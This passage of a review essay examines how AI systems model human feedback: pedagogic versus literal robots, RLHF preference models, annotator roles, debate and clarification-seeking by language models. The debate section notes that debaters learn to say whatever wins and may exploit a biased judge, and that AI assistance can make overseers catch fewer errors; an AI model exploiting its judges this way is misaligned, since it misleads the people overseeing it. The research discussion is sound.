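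This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also departed from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal robot handles these better. They reached this conclusion by elimination, and it is hard to check without knowing what the departures were.

Shah offered a more general reason in the Alignment Newsletter. A literal robot assumes the human may take any of the many paths that earn nearly the most reward, while a pedagogic robot assumes the human will take one of the few that best communicate the reward function. The literal robot therefore spreads its probability over more paths and draws weaker conclusions from any one of them. If he is right, the lesson applies to every model that expects a narrow range of human behavior, whether or not the model involves teaching.

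One of Milli and Dragan's results fits poorly with this explanation. Mixing some of the literal model into the pedagogic one spreads the probability out and describes the teachers far better. Even a 1% share of either model in the mixture improved the fit a great deal, presumably because each pure model gave almost no probability to some moves that people made. Yet the pedagogic robot's guesses were no more accurate with the mixed model.

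### Predicting behaviour and inferring goals

Milli and Dragan point out that a human model can be good at predicting what someone with a known goal will do and still be bad at inferring the goal from behaviour. A robot needs to infer goals, but researchers usually fit their models to predict behaviour, so a better description of people can fail to help the robot.

They measure the two abilities by multiplying probabilities over all the examples in a dataset. The predictive likelihood multiplies the probabilities a model gives to each behaviour, given the true goal. The inferential likelihood multiplies the probabilities it gives to each true goal, given the behaviour. Their demonstration uses nine examples, two goals and three behaviours, and both models start from even odds between the goals:

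| Behaviour | Times seen, goal 1 | Times seen, goal 2 | Model A, goal 1 | Model A, goal 2 | Model B, goal 1 | Model B, goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| x₃ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Model A predicts better. Its predictive likelihood is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, four times Model B's (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵. For inference, x₁ and x₃ make no difference, because under both models they identify the goal with certainty. Only the three cases of x₂ count. Model A is undecided in each of them, so its inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 1/8. Model B gives goal 1 a probability of 1/3 and goal 2 a probability of 2/3, so it scores 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/27, which is higher. (The paper prints the exponent as 3, a slip that would give 8/81 and reverse the conclusion.)

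The example is less damning than it looks. Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly. It loses only because both models treat the goals as equally likely, although goal 2 came up twice as often as goal 1, and Model B's mistake happens to cancel that error. With starting probabilities of 1/3 for goal 1 and 2/3 for goal 2, Model A would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and Model B 16/125 (0.128).

Still, the general point doesn't depend on wrong starting odds. A model could be exactly right about how often each goal leads to the ambiguous behaviour, but badly wrong about which of several unmistakable behaviours people prefer. It would predict behaviour poorly but infer goals as well as any model can. Designers therefore can't choose a human model just by checking how well it fits what people do. They could fit models directly for inferring goals, but this is harder to optimise because the score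 for each example then depends on the probability the model gives the observed behaviour under every possible goal.

### A robot that the human cannot correct

Lazarski and Fisac replied to Milli and Dragan in July 2026. They acknowledge the concern that a pedagogic robot may be more sensitive to errors in its model of the human, but they argue that such a robot gives people more control whether or not that model is accurate. They think a literal robot can leave a person with no way to get what they want.

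Their case rests on the block-building game, in which the human and then the robot each add one block to a stack of two. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order, so a literal human who wants B starts at the side only half the time. If the literal robot starts with a probability b that the goal is A, then after a side block it has

P(A | side) = b / (b + (1 − b) × 1/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

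Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because assuming a more rational human cannot raise the belief further. If b is 1/4, the ceiling is 0.4, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If the human starts with a block on top instead, the robot becomes sure of B and completes it with a side block. A person who wants A therefore cannot get the robot to complete it, and the same is true whenever b is below 1/3.

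The ceiling applies to a single observation. In the grass example, the literal robot could keep watching until it was no longer unsure, but here it finishes the shape before the human gets another turn. The objection is therefore strongest when a robot has to act on very little evidence.

A pedagogic robot can exceed a literal robot's ceiling because it treats a side block as a signal for A. As the rationality it assumes in the human grows without limit, its belief in A approaches certainty, whatever its initial belief. At lower levels the effect can be small. With b at 1/4 and the robot's rationality parameter at 1, Lazarski and Fisac's formulas give a belief in A of about 40% if the human's parameter is 1, which is no higher than the literal ceiling, about 86% if it is 5, and 99% if it is 10. High confidence thus depends on assuming that the person reasons quite precisely about how a literal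 robot would respond.

Now suppose that the person is literal and wants B. Half the time they place the block at the side. The fully confident pedagogic robot is then certain that they want A, and it is wrong. A literal robot would have completed B correctly. If people want A a quarter of the time, the pairs build the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 75% | 62.5% |
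| Pedagogic human | 75% | 100% |

These numbers follow Milli and Dragan's ranking. The pedagogic robot does better on average if more than a third of people teach. If people wanted A only a tenth of the time, about 78% would have to teach for the pedagogic robot to do better, because it would more often override a correct expectation.

Lazarski and Fisac are right about control in this game. With the pedagogic robot, a person can get any shape by making the right first move, while with the literal robot no move leads to A when b is low. But this helps only a person who knows which move to make. Someone who wants B but doesn't know that a side block means A will ask for the wrong shape half the time, and the robot will have no uncertainty that might make it stop and check.

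Neither paper shows how people would handle this. Lazarski and Fisac tested no human participants, and their empirical results are beliefs computed from the models for a range of starting odds and levels of rationality. Milli and Dragan's demonstrations came from real people, but those people were teaching another person and never saw a robot respond, so they had no chance to notice a misunderstanding and change how they taught. Malik and colleagues' small trial let people play with the robots, but the experimenter had told them which one expected to be taught. Milli and Dragan would prefer to work on the human side, by making robots that are easier to teach.

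## Training people to fit the system, and systems that learn meaning from people

Shah suggests two ways to reduce the mismatch between what people mean by their feedback and how a system interprets it. People can learn to give feedback in the form the system is designed to use, or the system can learn from people what their feedback means.

### What overseers would have to learn

Shah points out that the field already trains AI researchers in this way, since they learn to write reward functions that produce the behaviour they want. He also treats giving feedback as a problem of human-computer interaction. Developers began with direct programming, moved on to reward functions, and are now trying comparisons, rankings and demonstrations, which they hope will give people easier ways to control a system.

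Shah also suggests training overseers to be more careful. They might think hard about consequences, avoid risks and prefer choices that keep options open, so that the system learns to do the same. He hopes they could relax once the system has learned these concepts.

Training people to be careful can conflict with training them to be easy to interpret. Suppose an overseer has learned to choose a safe plan over a slightly better but riskier one. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the safe plan is worth more to that person. Shah may want it to learn this, but if the overseer later becomes less careful, the system will treat the laxer choices as evidence that caution matters less. To avoid this, the system's model of human behavior would have to account for how the overseers were trained.

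### Fitting people to a preference model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can learn to give feedback in the expected form. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward function to people's comparisons and then trains a system to earn a high reward. To do this it needs a preference model, a human model that gives the probability of someone preferring one option to another under a given reward function. Two of the models they studied compare short stretches of behaviour:

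Partial return: P(prefer path 1) = logistic(reward on path 1 − reward on path 2)

Regret: P(prefer path 1) = logistic(regret of path 2 − regret of path 1)

Here logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and regret is how much a path reduces the best total reward still achievable. Suppose a delivery van loses a point per move, gains a point per coin and gains 50 points for reaching a goal six moves away. One path goes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, with no more coins on the way back. The other goes three moves towards the goal.

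| Path | Reward so far | Best possible final score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away, with a coin | −2 | 39 | 5 |
| Towards the goal | −3 | 44 | 0 |

Partial return predicts that someone will prefer the coin path 73% of the time, while regret predicts that they will prefer the other path 99% of the time. Most people would presumably want the van to head for its goal. An algorithm that assumes partial return can only attribute their choice to the rewards on those three moves, so it may infer that they dislike coins.

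Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught online workers the rules and rewards of a similar game and then asked them to compare pairs of paths. They tried three interventions. In one, they displayed each path's reward or regret next to it, which nobody could do in practice without already knowing the reward function. In another, they taught people to calculate the quantity and gave them practice pairs with corrections. In the simplest, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret). The table gives the share of choices that matched each model with its noise removed:

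| Intervention | People per group | Partial return, control | Partial return, influenced | Regret, control | Regret, influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39–43 | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

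Showing people the numbers and training them both had significant effects for both models, partial return and regret. When people trained on one game and then judged another, only the training in partial return carried over. The researchers suspect fatigue, because people who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to stay focused. Rewording the question worked only for partial return. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to steer people towards a third model, based on expected outcomes, moved them significantly towards regret instead.

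These figures come from small, selected samples. The researchers removed 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment for failing comprehension or attention checks. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from the control group but one of 11 from the group taught regret, so the groups may not have been comparable. Their tests also compared individual choices, and the almost 500 choices in each trained group came from only ten people. The p-values are therefore weak evidence about how another ten people would behave.

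Designers can also switch to a model that better fits how people already choose, which is easier than training them. In the training experiment, untrained people's choices matched partial return 53.7% of the time and regret 68.8% of the time. Switching from partial return to regret would therefore gain 15 percentage points, and training would then add about seven.

### When people conform and the system still learns the wrong thing

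Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also fitted reward functions to the choices and checked how often the resulting behaviour was near-optimal. Showing people the numbers generally helped, and so did training them on regret. In the ordinary game, rewording the question also helped, even for regret, where it had barely changed people's choices. Training people on partial return made their choices fit the model much better, but the rewards learned from those choices were worse than the control group's.

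The researchers trace this at least partly to a flaw in the partial return model. Most of the pairs they used compared two paths of three moves. Adding a constant c to the reward for every move raises both totals by 3c and leaves the difference unchanged, so these comparisons can't reveal c. But c strongly affects behaviour. If each move loses a point, the van should finish quickly, while if each move earns a point, it should drive around forever. Only pairs in which one path ends early can reveal c. Adding 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the goal early improved the learned rewards.

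Following Shah's advice to give feedback that the system will interpret correctly therefore takes more than conforming to the assumed model. People can conform closely and still leave the system unable to distinguish reward functions that lead to very different behaviour. The interface designer also has to choose comparisons that tell those functions apart.

### Expression, preference and whose judgement it is

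Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their method doesn't change what a person wants (their reward function), only how the person turns it into a preference. They also considered whether the interventions had merely taught people the game's rewards better. If so, people's choices should have fitted both preference models better, and they did not.

This supports their answer for the game, but it doesn't show whether the answer holds for people's own values. The researchers supplied the reward function, so participants had no personal stake in whether coins were good. Participants also didn't always agree with the rule they were following. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those taught to choose the higher "score so far" gave that rule an average of 4.2, compared with 6.3 for the regret rule. Many were reporting the result of a calculation. That is harmless if the algorithm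 treats their answers as calculations, but anyone who later reused the data as a record of people's preferences would misread it.

Whether this kind of training is appropriate also depends on why the designers are asking people for feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people who judge a language model's outputs. Under "extension", annotators apply the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under "evidence", they supply information about a fact or a community's views. Under "authority", they have some right to decide, as a representative sample of the public.

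OpenAI's InstructGPT project is Coyne's main example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they tended to reject annotator applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That filter makes sense if annotators stand in for the designers, but it would defeat the purpose if they were meant to represent the public. A company that used it and then claimed public backing for the result would be shifting its own responsibility onto the public. Coyne recommends different procedures for different questions. Designers can decide a chatbot's tone, but medical doses should be based on evidence, and deciding whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy requires public authority.

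Coyne's distinction separates Shah's two kinds of training. Teaching people how an algorithm will interpret a comparison is compatible with all three roles, as long as they can still express what they think. Teaching them to be risk-averse changes what they say, which is acceptable if they are extending the designers' judgement, and perhaps if caution makes them more accurate. But if they represent the public, it amounts to telling them how to vote. Vague instructions are also a problem. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which, as Coyne notes, leaves open whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views.

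### Inheriting meaning from human reasoning

Shah's other route doesn't require anyone to write down a model of humans, because a sufficiently powerful imitator of people could work out what others want from what they say, as people do. He thinks the same is true of two proposals for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In iterated amplification, people break a hard question into easier ones, and an AI system learns to give answers consistent with that breakdown. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Systems trained in either way learn from human reasoning and so, on Shah's account, also learn the meanings people attach to words.

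He adds that overseers would still need training, because the debaters learn to say whatever wins. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier, because a good judge can follow arguments they could not have produced, while a biased judge rewards debaters for exploiting the bias. The essay proposes looking for "superjudges", by analogy with amateur forecasters who outperform many professionals, and notes that brief training in probability improved people's forecasts for a year or more.

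One of the essay's informal trials shows that a debate can leave a judge's misunderstanding uncorrected. Two people debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who sided with the one who was lying. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't notice, so never corrected it. In the next trial, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout.

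Experiments with AI debaters have since given some support for relying on human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views judged claims about COVID-19. After a debate, 8.6% of their judgements changed from right to wrong, compared with 22.9% after advice from a single AI. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser did not improve it.

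Other kinds of help can make overseers less watchful. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and found that people with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. Practice may be an alternative. In one experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters improved with practice until AI assistance no longer helped them, and the paper suggests building assistants that teach raters.

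### Do language models understand what people want?

Language models are the obvious test of Shah's claim about imitation because they first learn by predicting text that people wrote. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well 14 of them find out what a user wants. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which some of the relevant facts are hidden.) Another language model plays the user, who knows the real task but begins with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy" when the goal is to buy a toy excavator. The model being tested can ask questions for up to 15 turns and decides when to stop. Its ranking of 15 candidate tasks shows whether it has found the right one.

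With vague users, the models put the right task first 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for coding. Random guessing would score about 7%. The GPT-5.4 family usually stopped after one to three turns. On shopping, the models performed about equally well once they knew the task, but they differed widely in how well they identified it.

Dai and colleagues then put 50 people in the assistant's place, with simulated users who gave clearer requests for five products. People found the right product 48.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model and about 25% for the median model on the same products. People's lead over the median model is much clearer than their lead over the best model. The latter is uncertain because the standard errors are 7.1 and 6.0 points, and people did better than every model on only three of the five products.

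To find out why, the researchers gave the models transcripts of the conversations people had led. The median score rose to 49.5%, and eight models beat the people who had asked the questions. This is good evidence for part of Shah's claim. Without a hand-written model of human behavior, the models could interpret users' answers about as well as a person could, though they were worse at getting users to give those answers.

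This skill may be fairly easy to improve. Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the shopping task. Its accuracy rose only from 15.2% to 23.6%, but the share of cases in which it was confidently wrong fell from 53.0% to 18.8%. The researchers ran all the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and newer models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Developers also train these models on feedback, not just to imitate, and the experiment can't show whether their haste comes from the feedback.

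### Putting the human model back

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased. Their system, REVOIR, returns to CIRL and gives the assistant an explicit model of the user. A language model proposes several possible intentions behind a request and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then plays a user with each intention to predict how that user would answer a question or react to a mistake. REVOIR asks a question only if the expected benefit, minus the burden on the user, is greater than that of acting at once.

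Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Acting on the right reading is worth 1, acting on the wrong one is worth 0, and each question the user answers or correction they make subtracts 0.1.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act, with no chance of correction | 0.60 |
| Ask, then act | 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 |
| Act, and let the user correct a mistake | 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96 |

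Asking a clarifying question is worthwhile if the action is final, but it is better to act first if the user can easily correct a mistake. In tests on ambiguous questions with a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell once users could correct mistakes.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask them, which satisfied 44%. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked.

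REVOIR has features of both kinds of system that Shah distinguishes, those with a stated human model and those that learn one by imitation. The language model supplies the way a person who wants non-dairy milk would talk, so nobody wrote a formula for it. But the designers did specify that users answer the questions they are asked and correct any answer that misses their intention. All the users in the main experiments were simulated, although human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

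Real users may be less attentive. If the user in the example noticed only half of the assistant's mistakes, acting first would be worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.78, and asking would be the better choice again. An assistant that expected every mistake to be corrected would keep acting first and take the user's silence as agreement.
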